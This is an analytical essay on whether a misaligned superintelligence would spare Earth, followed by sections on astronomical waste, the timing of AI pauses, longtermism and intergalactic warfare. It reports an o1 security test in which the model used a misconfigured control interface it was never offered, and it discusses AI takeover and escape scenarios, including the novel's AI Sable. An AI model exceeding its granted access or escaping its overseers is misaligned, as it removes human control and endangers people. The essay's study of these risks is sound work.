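With R at 6,400 kilometres and d at 150 million kilometres, the Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that built a Dyson swarm inside the Earth's orbit could leave a gap for this light and lose almost nothing. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that the small loss wouldn't be reason enough for an AI to leave the gap. He points out that the same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77.18, and that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford to.

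He means the comparison narrowly. Wealth makes a gift cheap, but the giver still needs a reason to make it. An AI that cared about people could keep them alive even if energy were scarce, and one that didn't care would have no reason to leave the gap, however many stars it owned. The cost also depends on what the AI would be preserving:

| What the AI provides for | Power (watts) | Share of the Sun's output |
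|---|---|---|
| Human bodies alone, at 100 W each | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Humanity at its present energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A gap in the swarm would not be enough to keep the Earth habitable. If the swarm were at Mercury's distance, the Earth would receive about as much infrared from its waste heat as it now receives in sunlight. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, points out that this heat would be added to the Earth's normal sunlight. That would warm the Earth by about 60 K.

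Nate Soares, who helped to prove the theorem about "cheap lunches", writes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the Earth would freeze over if an AI wrapped the Sun in a Dyson sphere without leaving a gap. Infrared from a swarm inside Earth's orbit could keep the planet from freezing, unless the AI sent the heat elsewhere, but the planet would be dark and its plants would die. To spare the Earth, the builders would have to deliberately leave a gap and point their radiators away from the planet, which might take very little of their resources.

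An AI might also want the Sun's matter more than its light. *On Eating the Sun*, a forum essay, calls the Sun the most "nutritious" thing nearby because it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. Taking it apart would end sunlight, but the AI could supply the light Earth needs from a fusion-powered lamp. Fusing about 270 kilograms of hydrogen a second would match all the sunlight that now reaches the planet. Doing this for five billion years would use about one part in 50 billion of the Sun's mass.

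An AI would give up more by leaving the Earth's rock and metal alone than by leaving the Earth its sunlight, since the planet holds about half the mass of the four rocky planets. But Mercury has enough material for a swarm of solar collectors, and lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about a seventh as much energy as lifting it off the Earth. The Earth would matter mainly because the AI's first factories would be there.

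### Overheating the Earth

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about those factories in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable escapes its makers and builds fusion plants. According to a review on I'd Rather Be Writing, the plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for people, but not for factories, and the oceans boil away. The New Zealand magazine The Listener describes darkness under a Dyson swarm as another way Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die.

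The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its surface, and radiates the same amount back into space. If industry adds q watts per square metre, the planet's radiating temperature settles at

T = [(240 + q) / σ]^(1/4)

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. With no industry this gives 255 K. The surface is about 33 K warmer than that, because greenhouse gases trap heat. Humanity's 2 × 10¹³ watts, spread over the whole planet, add only 0.04 watts per square metre.

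| Heat released on Earth (watts) | Compared with today | Per square metre | Rise in radiating temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0.04 W | 0.01 K |
| 2 × 10¹⁵ | 100 times | 4 W | 1 K |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,000 times | 40 W | 10 K |
| 1.7 × 10¹⁷ (equal to all incoming sunlight) | 8,500 times | 340 W | 60 K |

A 60 K rise would bring the average surface temperature to about 75 °C. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which traps more heat and would raise the temperature further. Boiling away the oceans would take about 700 years even if all the heat in the last row went into the water, so people would die long before that happened.

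Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, since they mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway.

Exponential growth leaves little time between a harmless level and a deadly one. Going from the second row to the last takes between six and seven doublings. That is about six years at Binder's estimate of one doubling a year for an automated economy, or about six months with monthly doublings. The AI could avoid this by moving its heavy industry into space, where radiators can face an empty sky, but this would cause some delay.

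### What a delay would cost

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, focused on this delay in his reply in the discussion under Soares's essay. He thinks pollution and heat from rapid industrialisation are a more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere, and guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. He estimates that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources in total. Ryan Greenblatt similarly thinks, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, and would use well under a billionth of the AI's resources.

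Ord's figures for how fast the reachable universe is shrinking support them. Each year of delay puts about one in 5 billion reachable galaxies out of reach, so the AI would lose about one part in 60 billion by waiting a month and about one part in a billion by waiting five years.

A delay of one month may be too optimistic, though. Suppose the AI kept its heat output on Earth at the 1 K level, and that this left its industry in space six doublings behind. It would lose six months if industry doubled every month, and six years if it doubled every year. Industry in space might not depend much on Earth, since Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury starts with a single square kilometre of solar panels. But even with a six-year delay, the AI would lose only about a billionth of the galaxies.

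The Earth's resources are worth far more to an AI at the start than later. Soares suggests that it might burn the biosphere for fuel. Burning all the living things on Earth would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules. The Sun gives off that much in about 50 microseconds, but the same energy would run today's world economy for more than thirty years. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would begin its work on Earth, and that people would die because they were at "ground zero".

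An AI would lose much more by delaying if it had competitors. If industry doubles every month, an AI that pauses for a month while its rival keeps growing ends up half its rival's size. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, that AI would have no rival and would give up the least by sparing the Earth.

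Impatience would have a similar effect. An AI that valued results a year from now 0.001 per cent less than results today would count a month's delay as a loss of nearly one part in a million. That is more than 40,000 times the share of galaxies it would lose through the delay. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less to gain from a takeover and would be more willing to make a deal with people.

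### Whether it would stop at enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with even one goal that has no limit, such as defending what it had made against aliens who might arrive millions of years later, would keep gathering energy. They are answering the hope that it would be easygoing and stop after taking a few power stations' worth.

This is a good answer to the idea of an easygoing AI, but the same reasoning can also favour people. If small leftover preferences determine how the AI uses its last billionth of resources, a small preference for leaving people alone could affect that choice too.

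Yudkowsky also expects companies to build AIs that try hard, because those are the ones that solve difficult problems and make money. *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page of the book's supplement, adds that nobody knows how to make an AI that would stay lazy as it became superintelligent.

Yudkowsky's evidence is a security test of o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Evaluators asked it to break into a computer and retrieve hidden text, but a bug had kept the target machine from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the text. He argues that training an AI to solve hard problems also trains this kind of tenacity.

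In the test, o1 took access that nobody had offered it because the access helped with its task. It used the access only to get the text, so the test doesn't show that it would seek resources without limit. Laboratories and outside institutes now test far more capable systems. Their reports can show whether a system takes more access or computing power than its task needs and whether it stops when people tell it to, but not what it would do with a star. Yudkowsky says nobody has ever offered easygoing people the universe, so their modest lives prove little about what they would do with it. Small tests likewise prove little about what an AI would do with resources on that scale, whether it behaves well or greedily in them.

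He also points to Stockfish, a chess program that contests every pawn, and says a version that gave some up would be no simpler to build. A commenter under the LessWrong version of his essay disagrees, citing HexHex, an AI that learned the board game Hex by maximising its chance of winning. Once its win is certain, HexHex takes more moves than it needs, and its developers couldn't easily train it to finish sooner. So trained systems don't always take every advantage. But HexHex still wins, and an AI that was similarly slow to finish would have no particular reason to avoid the Earth.

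### Buying sunlight with work

People might instead pay for their sunlight. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50 hours to make the same. If Freedonia trades 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

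The law of comparative advantage assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't imply that Freedonia would lose by taking Sylvania's land, and it didn't save the horses that became unprofitable to feed once people had cars. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the law also doesn't keep wages above what a person needs to survive.

Feeding one person takes about 2,000 square metres of cropland, which receives about 400,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that converted a fifth of that sunlight would supply 80,000 watts. By Sharma's figures for 2026 hardware, this could run about eight computers that each match the processing rate of a human brain, and better chips would raise the number. If each computer could do one person's job, an AI that cared only about output would use the land to feed a person only if that person's work was worth more than the work of all eight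 computers.

Another argument relies on people's property rather than their labour. A commenter under the essay expects AIs to grow rich within the existing system of law and property, and to keep to it because war usually leaves them worse off than a compromise. Someone else replies that people would then produce nothing and live off investments or taxes on the AIs. That income would end if the AIs agreed among themselves to stop paying.

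The commenter's argument is strongest while an AI still needs power stations and chip factories that people control. People could use that period to bargain for the Earth's safety. But once the AI no longer needed people, they could not enforce the bargain, and it would protect them only if the AI had some other reason to keep it.

### Caring a little

Since sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources, Christiano thinks the outcome depends on whether it would care about them even slightly. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than this on protecting nature and on honouring gods they don't believe in. He sees many ways for an AI to end up caring slightly about the civilisation that made it, because the process that forms its preferences seems messy. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training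 on human writing might be enough to make an AI care this much.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay also objects to the comparison with Arnault, because people would be asking to keep sunlight they already have. It would be more like Arnault seizing your company when it earned $77 a year, making it worth billions, and then refusing you a $77 pension. The fact that people had the sunlight first distinguishes them from the countless other things an AI could spend a billionth of its resources on, but only if the AI cares about what it took and from whom.

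Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that the AI would have to care in exactly the right way. Its slight concern would be mixed with its other preferences, just as people who love nature might still remove the parasites. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's end, or count all animals equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind. Another commenter worries that an AI with a trillionth of its values devoted to protecting people could have another trillionth devoted to watching its enemies suffer.

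These examples are better evidence that people might not get a good future than that they would all die. But the two sides disagree less about death than they seem to. Soares says he would count an AI replacing us with improved copies as killing us, and Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI drastically changes someone without their consent.

Slight concern for people could also fail to keep them alive if the AI took the Earth apart. People can get air and food without the AI's help while the planet is intact, but the AI would have to build and supply shelters for them once its machines began dismantling it. If the AI were willing to give up a trillionth of its resources for people, that share would easily be enough once it controlled the Sun, but might not be while it had only the Earth.

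### Being watched

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if it thought someone might judge how it treated them. It can't be sure that it isn't in a simulation someone built to test how it treats its makers. It might also one day meet aliens who would judge it by what it had done. *Message to Any Future AI* and *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* collect arguments of this kind and address them directly to AIs that may read them in the future.

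Suppose an AI expects to lose everything if it fails such a test, and sparing people means giving up one part in 60 billion of what it has. It should then spare them if it thinks the chance of a test is higher than one in 60 billion. But an observer might reward something else, such as fast expansion. The AI's choice therefore depends on how much more likely it thinks an observer is to reward mercy than to punish it, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

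Christiano finds arguments of this kind quite strong when so little is at stake. Soares finds them relatively implausible, though he accepts that an AI might store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. He thinks most people who ask why an AI would kill them aren't asking about that scenario.

### How likely is it?

In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They add that their book's title isn't a claim of certainty, just as shouting "You'll die!" at a friend lifting a glass of poison isn't.

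Greenblatt gives rough estimates for a world in which misaligned AIs have taken over. He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that they have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason isn't enough. Slight reasons would therefore save people from industrial expansion about 70 per cent of the time. After allowing for AIs that care more than slightly, he estimates a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. When he includes deaths during the takeover and AIs that want to kill people, the chance of extinction rises to about 25 per cent, and he expects about half of all people to die.

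A commenter who shares much of Greenblatt's reasoning thinks there is at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI that took over would care about people even slightly. The commenter's main reason is that if people had managed to make an AI care about them at all, it probably wouldn't have taken over. If the figure is 15 per cent rather than 85, slight reasons to spare people would save them only 12 per cent of the time, rather than 70. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from this number, which nobody has found a way to measure.

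Greenblatt doubts that the answer should change what people do now, because even if everyone survived an AI takeover, humanity would have lost control of its future. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

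## From the size of the future to the priorities of AI safety

Even if everyone survived an AI takeover, humanity would still lose almost everything beyond the Earth. How much that loss should matter today depends on an argument about the size of the future, which Bostrom made in *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom begins with starlight that goes unused. He estimates that the supercluster around the Milky Way has 10¹³ stars, and assumes that machines around each one could do 10⁴² operations a second. If a human mind needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, the machines could run 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore loses 10³⁸ potential lives, each a century long, or about 10²⁹ lives a second. A more cautious version, with ten billion biological people around each star, still loses over ten trillion potential lives a second.

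A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much well-being they produce in total, seems bound to hurry, and effective accelerationists do want to hurry. Bostrom thinks this overlooks a much larger loss. His argument has five premises:

1. The reachable universe could support vastly more worthwhile life than the Earth does.
2. The value of these lives adds up, and a life counts the same whenever someone lives it.
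3. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could hasten or delay expansion only by years or decades. A delay therefore loses a minute share of the total.
4. A catastrophe that wipes out intelligent life from Earth, or permanently and drastically limits what it can become, loses nearly all of the total.
5. People today can change the chance of such a catastrophe.

He concludes that utilitarians should put reducing this chance, which he calls existential risk, ahead of everything else. Reducing it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of a billion years. It would be worth a delay of closer to 50 million years on Ord's figures for how fast galaxies become unreachable.

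Bostrom says a weaker version of the second premise would do, in which a significant part of what matters adds up in this way. He also thinks the argument survives some discounting of the future. The discounting would have to be extremely mild, though. Even at 0.1 per cent a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of a life today.

### A two-year pause

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses two proposals from this year's debate about slowing the development of the most capable AI systems. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for safety work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests capping the existential risk from each leading company, for example at 1 per cent a month.

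A two-year pause would put about six of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of reach. By the reasoning Ord applies to a year's wait, the pause is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good future by a larger fraction than that. If the chance would otherwise be 80 per cent, the pause has to cut the risk by at least two to three chances in ten billion. Bostrom's rougher estimate of how much delay a given cut in risk is worth puts the minimum at nearly two in a billion.

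Nobody can measure a risk that finely, so this calculation can't show that a pause is a good idea, only that lost galaxies are no reason to refuse one. By the same reasoning, a pause that *raised* the risk by one part in a billion could be a mistake, so the decision should depend on whether a pause makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

Gan models a company that divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. The company has to keep the monthly danger under a cap of about 1 per cent, and no stage of development may arrive more than a year late. Without protection, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If all the computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17 months. The company has 30 months, because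 development takes 18 months at full speed and may run a year late. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both limits.

In this scenario, going at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. One plan that puts safety research first lowers that to 8 per cent. The company can start late because its computing power quadruples every year, so after a year's wait an eighth of its computing power does the work that half would have done before. The reduction in risk is more than a billion times what is needed to make up for the galaxies lost by waiting a year.

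Gan makes clear that the 75 per cent figure and the assumed productivity are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and if the reduction is very small, a year's pause might achieve almost nothing.

### Other costs of waiting

People face other dangers while they wait for safer AI, such as engineered diseases and nuclear war, and many of them will die of old age. If waiting loses a share h of what matters each year, and the risk from AI falls at a rate r, then the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

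h / (h + r)

Before then, delaying another year for safety work gains more than it loses. The table shows this comparison for a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

| What waiting loses | Cut in risk that justifies a two-year wait | Best total wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxies | 0.00000003 points | 176 years | 2 in a billion |
| The whole future, through other existential dangers of 0.3% a year | 0.5 points | 19 years | 3% |
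| The remaining lives of people now alive | 4 points | 8 months | 19% |

The galaxies are by far the smallest loss. The second row is consistent with Binder's 2021 paper *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warned that selfish developers would accept more risk, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. In the table's example, a developer who cared only about living longer would wait if the risk were 30 per cent. If a new technique halved the risk to 15 per cent, that developer would launch at once, whereas someone who cared about the whole future would keep working on safety.

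The last row follows a model in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If it cured ageing, he assumes everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so 1,400 more years on average. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that everyone dies, launching increases life expectancy when

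(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is much less useful than it looks, because launching later is also an option. According to a note in the paper, x can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The same inequality would then justify killing 97 per cent of humanity outright so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which almost nobody would accept.

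Bostrom's more careful models allow for waiting. The values in the next table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume a risk that falls by a tenth each year. Each column adds an assumption to those of the column before it. The last column assumes that extra years of life count for less the more years a person already has.

| Starting risk | Years of life only | Future discounted by 3% a year | Life afterwards twice as good | Diminishing value |
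|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Even someone who counts only existing people should wait years before deploying a dangerous AI system if the danger is high and safety work is reducing it. The wait is shorter if safety work progresses very fast, because it is soon done, and usually also if it progresses very slowly, because waiting then achieves little. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the system exists and researchers can test it, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

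In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A reply in the forum discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, defends studying the view as one part of a more plausible ethics, and accepts that people also want good lives for their children. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it also means nobody should take the model's waiting times as a recommendation.

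### Rivals and bad pauses

How long a company can afford to wait depends on its rivals. If a company could cut its own risk from 20 to 15 per cent by waiting two years, but its rival would launch at 40 per cent, waiting would reduce the overall danger only if the chance of being overtaken were below 20 per cent. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Bostrom thinks it is unclear which developer is ahead, and puts any lead at a few months.

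He likes the idea of a leading company pausing to use its lead for safety work, partly because the pause would end on its own when a competitor caught up. But a lead of a few months leaves little time for that work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a much longer halt, because five years might not be enough. It also argues for worldwide enforcement, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

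Bostrom worries that a ban strict enough to work could become permanent, or that the system for enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarian rule. He also lists ways weaker pauses could fail: research might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, or chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that ending the pause brought a sudden, more dangerous jump.

A permanent ban on advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's 2003 definition, because it would drastically limit what life from Earth could become. The expected loss from a 1 per cent chance that a two-year pause became permanent would be nearly 30 million times the loss of galaxies during those two years. Someone who accepts *Astronomical Waste* should therefore care more about how a pause ends than about how long it lasts.

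### How misaligned AI differs from an asteroid

If an asteroid killed everyone, the stars' energy would go unused. A misaligned AI might capture all of it, with Dyson swarms and probes much like those its makers would have built. The waste would then lie in what the AI used the energy for. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that people who cite the phrase as a reason to care about the long-term future usually mean failed or flawed expansion, not delay.

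Bostrom's 2003 abstract defines safety as the probability that colonisation will eventually occur. That doesn't quite fit this case, because an AI that turned every galaxy into paperclips would satisfy the definition. His definition of existential risk fits better, because such an AI would still destroy nearly all of humanity's potential.

The two disasters also differ in whether anyone could make up for the loss. After an asteroid, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or aliens might eventually settle the region. An AI that controlled the region could prevent both. If a good human future is worth 100, and these successors would achieve 30 on average, the loss from the asteroid is 70. If the AI's own use of the galaxies is worth 5, the loss from the takeover is 95.

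These values are only illustrative, and different ones would change the ranking. A future in which an AI filled space with happy minds of its own might be worth 60, so its takeover would be less bad than the asteroid. If the AI relied on suffering minds instead, the result would be worse than an empty universe. The ranking depends on whether machines can have lives that go well or badly, and on what goals an AI that escaped human control would pursue.

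The size of the future affects which work is worth doing. Underground shelters might help humanity recover from a plague, but not from an AI that set out to take over the planet. Research on AIs' values could matter even if people lost control, because it could affect what happened to the galaxies afterwards. If an AI spared the Earth but took everything else, sparing it would add little to the total value of the future, though it would matter enormously to the people alive at the time.

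AI also affects other dangers. Bostrom argues in his 2026 paper that an aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, whereas a telescope that finds asteroids protects people only from asteroids. This is another reason to build superintelligence eventually rather than never.

### Whether the effects would last

The size of the future matters to the priorities of AI safety only if people today can make a difference that lasts. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether those effects fade faster than civilisation grows.

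He compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One pays for health programmes in poor countries and saves about 333 lives. The other goes towards preventing human extinction, and raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by p. Its value is

p × ∫ (E + S × n(t)) e^(−rt) dt

Here E is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, S is the yearly value per settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. The term e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the effect of the money by time t. A later catastrophe would cancel it, because humanity would then be gone whether or not the money had been spent. A new civilisation that took humanity's place would also cancel it, because the region would then have a civilisation either way.

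Tarsney chooses cautious numbers. He assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of light speed and average only 300 million people per star. To estimate p, he supposes that all of humanity's work for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The table gives the value of the extinction grant as a multiple of the health grant's.

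| Average time between cancelling events | Humanity settles space | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |

In the first column of results, the number of stars grows with the cube of time, so a difference that lasts ten times as long can be worth 10,000 times as much. The extinction grant is the better choice if cancelling events happen less than once every 7,400 years. If people never leave the Earth, it is the better choice only if those events happen less than once in about 80 million years.

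The results depend just as much on p, which Tarsney considers far too low. He cites a 2017 estimate that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which makes p five million times as large. On that estimate, the extinction grant would be the better choice even if humanity stayed on Earth and cancelling events came every 20 years, so whether humanity settled the galaxy would not affect which grant to choose. Finding out how much risk a given sum or policy removes may therefore be more useful for AI safety than refining estimates of the number of stars.

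### Risk that never goes away

David Thorstad makes a related objection that people who think the present is very dangerous usually overrate the value of surviving it. If every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, humanity can expect to survive (1 − r)/r more centuries. At 20 per cent that is four centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would raise it to five. At 1 per cent, doing so would raise the number from 99 to 100. If all centuries are equally valuable, the gain in both cases is one century's worth of life, which is large but not astronomical.

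People can easily confuse the risk in one century with the risk over all time. For humanity to have even a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk per century must be below about one in two million. Anyone who multiplies a small cut in this century's risk by a billion years of future life therefore assumes that later centuries are extremely safe.

Growth weakens the objection, since Tarsney's model also includes a constant risk but still gives very large values when that risk is low. The main reply is that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period that will end. Thorstad has argued against this, as Tarsney notes, and Tarsney has his own doubts. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but perhaps not from engineered diseases or hostile AI, and a century ago hardly anyone could have imagined the dangers that now worry people most.

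An aligned superintelligence may be the best candidate to end the dangerous period, because it might help prevent every other kind of catastrophe. But then the astronomical value of AI safety depends on AI being extremely dangerous now and extremely protective afterwards, which nobody has shown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that because many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk, doubts about whether AI would seek power also weaken the case for putting the far future ahead of poverty or disease.

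### Tiny chances of vast rewards

Uncertainty about how long effects last makes the case for longtermism look stronger, but in a way that many people distrust. Suppose someone is 99.9 per cent sure that cancelling events come every thousand years, and thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that they come every million years. By Tarsney's figures, the expected value of the extinction grant is then about 47,000 times that of the health grant, and nearly all of that value comes from the case they consider very unlikely.

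Dyson swarms have an even greater effect. With Bostrom's 2003 figures, a swarm could run 10²⁵ minds around one star, more than 10¹⁶ times as many as Tarsney's 300 million people. Even someone who gave such swarms only a one-in-a-billion chance would have to multiply the value of settling space by about 30 million. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny chances of astronomical rewards decide everything, and in a talk on his paper, Tarsney calls the dependence on such chances a remaining worry.

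The objection to acting on tiny probabilities applies most strongly to a single grant or career, which might change the chance of catastrophe by one part in ten million or much less. It applies less to a government's decision about whether to slow AI, if that decision could change the risk by several percentage points. Individual grants and careers can be compared to votes. One vote rarely decides an election, but if everyone ignored such small chances, nobody would vote. The comparison supports these individual efforts only if together they change the risk by a large amount.

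Someone might instead limit how good the future can be, say to a thousand times the value of the present generation's lives. Distant galaxies would then soon stop mattering. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save eight present lives on average and up to 8,000 lives' worth of future value. That is a good return on a million dollars, but it doesn't override every other cause. Losing six galaxies would matter even less than it would without the limit, so the limit gives no reason to rush.

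In 2014 Wei Dai asked on LessWrong whether the potential waste in our universe is too small to care about. His argument is for people who are unsure which moral view is right and want to divide their efforts fairly between several. He imagines two such views, one that wants as much good as possible and one that cares about people nearby, striking a bargain before anyone knows how much computing the universe could support. The first would get most of the resources if the universe turned out to be practically unlimited, and the second would get most of them if it turned out to be small. If dark energy stays constant, the total amount of computing is finite, so under this bargain most of the resources should now go to the second view.

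Nobody made this bargain, and it isn't obvious that a person should honour a deal they only would have made. A defender of the cosmic part could also reply that cosmologists may be wrong, and that even a slight chance of unlimited computing outweighs everything else. Critics could call that reply fanatical. Dai's question is useful mainly because it shows that "astronomical" means large compared with human lives now, and that the reachable universe can also look small.

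### Setting the distant future aside

People who care only about those alive today still have strong reasons to work on AI safety. Cutting the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. The health programme in Tarsney's comparison saves a life for about $3,000, and saving 80 million lives at that price would cost $240 billion. The true cost would be higher, because no health programme could keep saving lives that cheaply on such a scale.

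Bostrom was more reserved in 2003. He wrote that if nobody now alive will live to use the resources of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. Preventing it would be very important but wouldn't override everything else. Someone who accepts this view would have to ask, for each project, whether money spent on AI safety saves more lives than money spent on vitamins.

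They would probably favour work that brings benefits soon. Testing systems before release, keeping the ability to shut them down and stopping AIs from taking control all protect people now alive. A short pause once a dangerous system exists does too, if it gives researchers time to make that system safer. They would care much less about what an AI did with other galaxies, unless they hoped to live long enough to go there.

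They would disagree most sharply with Bostrom's utilitarian about a fifty-year pause. The pause would lose about 150 of 20 billion galaxies, but at the death rate in Bostrom's 2026 model, about seven in ten people alive today would die before it ended.

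## Who would hold the resources, and for how long

A rival that used a fifty-year pause to start settling space could take far more than the 150 galaxies lost to the delay, and the loss would be permanent if nobody could ever dislodge it. How long an early claim lasts depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in a war between galaxies.

### War between two galaxies

The AI researcher Beren Millidge analysed such a war in November 2025, and Rob Wiblin explains the analysis in a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In Millidge's scenario, two civilisations each control the energy of a whole galaxy, and the galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, like Andromeda and the Milky Way. Both have invented everything useful that known physics allows. The attacker can use lasers, fast projectiles or invasion ships.

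*Lasers* give no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. If Dyson swarms across the attacker's galaxy fired together, they might deliver 10³⁵ watts, about 1 per cent of the galaxy's starlight. Blowing the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the beam would do it in two milliseconds. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, which doesn't fit the figures he gives.)

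An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that no beam stays narrow over such a distance. The radius of the spot it makes is

r = 1.22 λL / D

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the mirror. With infrared light of 1 micrometre and a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide, the spot would have a radius of 29 million kilometres. Shrinking it to 300 kilometres would take an array of mirrors about 100 million kilometres wide, roughly two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The critique asks for an array at least a thousand times wider, but its own formula doesn't support that. The wide spot wouldn't save a planet either, since the Earth would still receive enough energy to destroy it in about half a day.

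The attacker's bigger problem is delay. Its picture of the target is 2.5 million years old, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit anyway. But a habitat (a large inhabited spacecraft) could fire its engines once in a random direction and be almost anywhere in a huge region when the beam arrives. The table shows results for an attacker that spreads the full 10³⁵ watts over that region, leaving out the pull of nearby stars.

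| Random change in speed | Radius of the region after 5 million years | Beam compared with sunlight at Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre a second | 1,100 Earth–Sun distances | 940 times as bright |
| 10 metres a second | 0.17 light years | 9 times as bright |
| 100 metres a second | 1.7 light years | a tenth as bright |

A change in velocity of 100 metres a second, less than half the speed of an airliner, makes the beam harmless. The attacker could sweep a narrow beam around instead, but burning through ten metres of steel everywhere in the Milky Way's disc would take a galaxy's entire starlight for about 200 million years.

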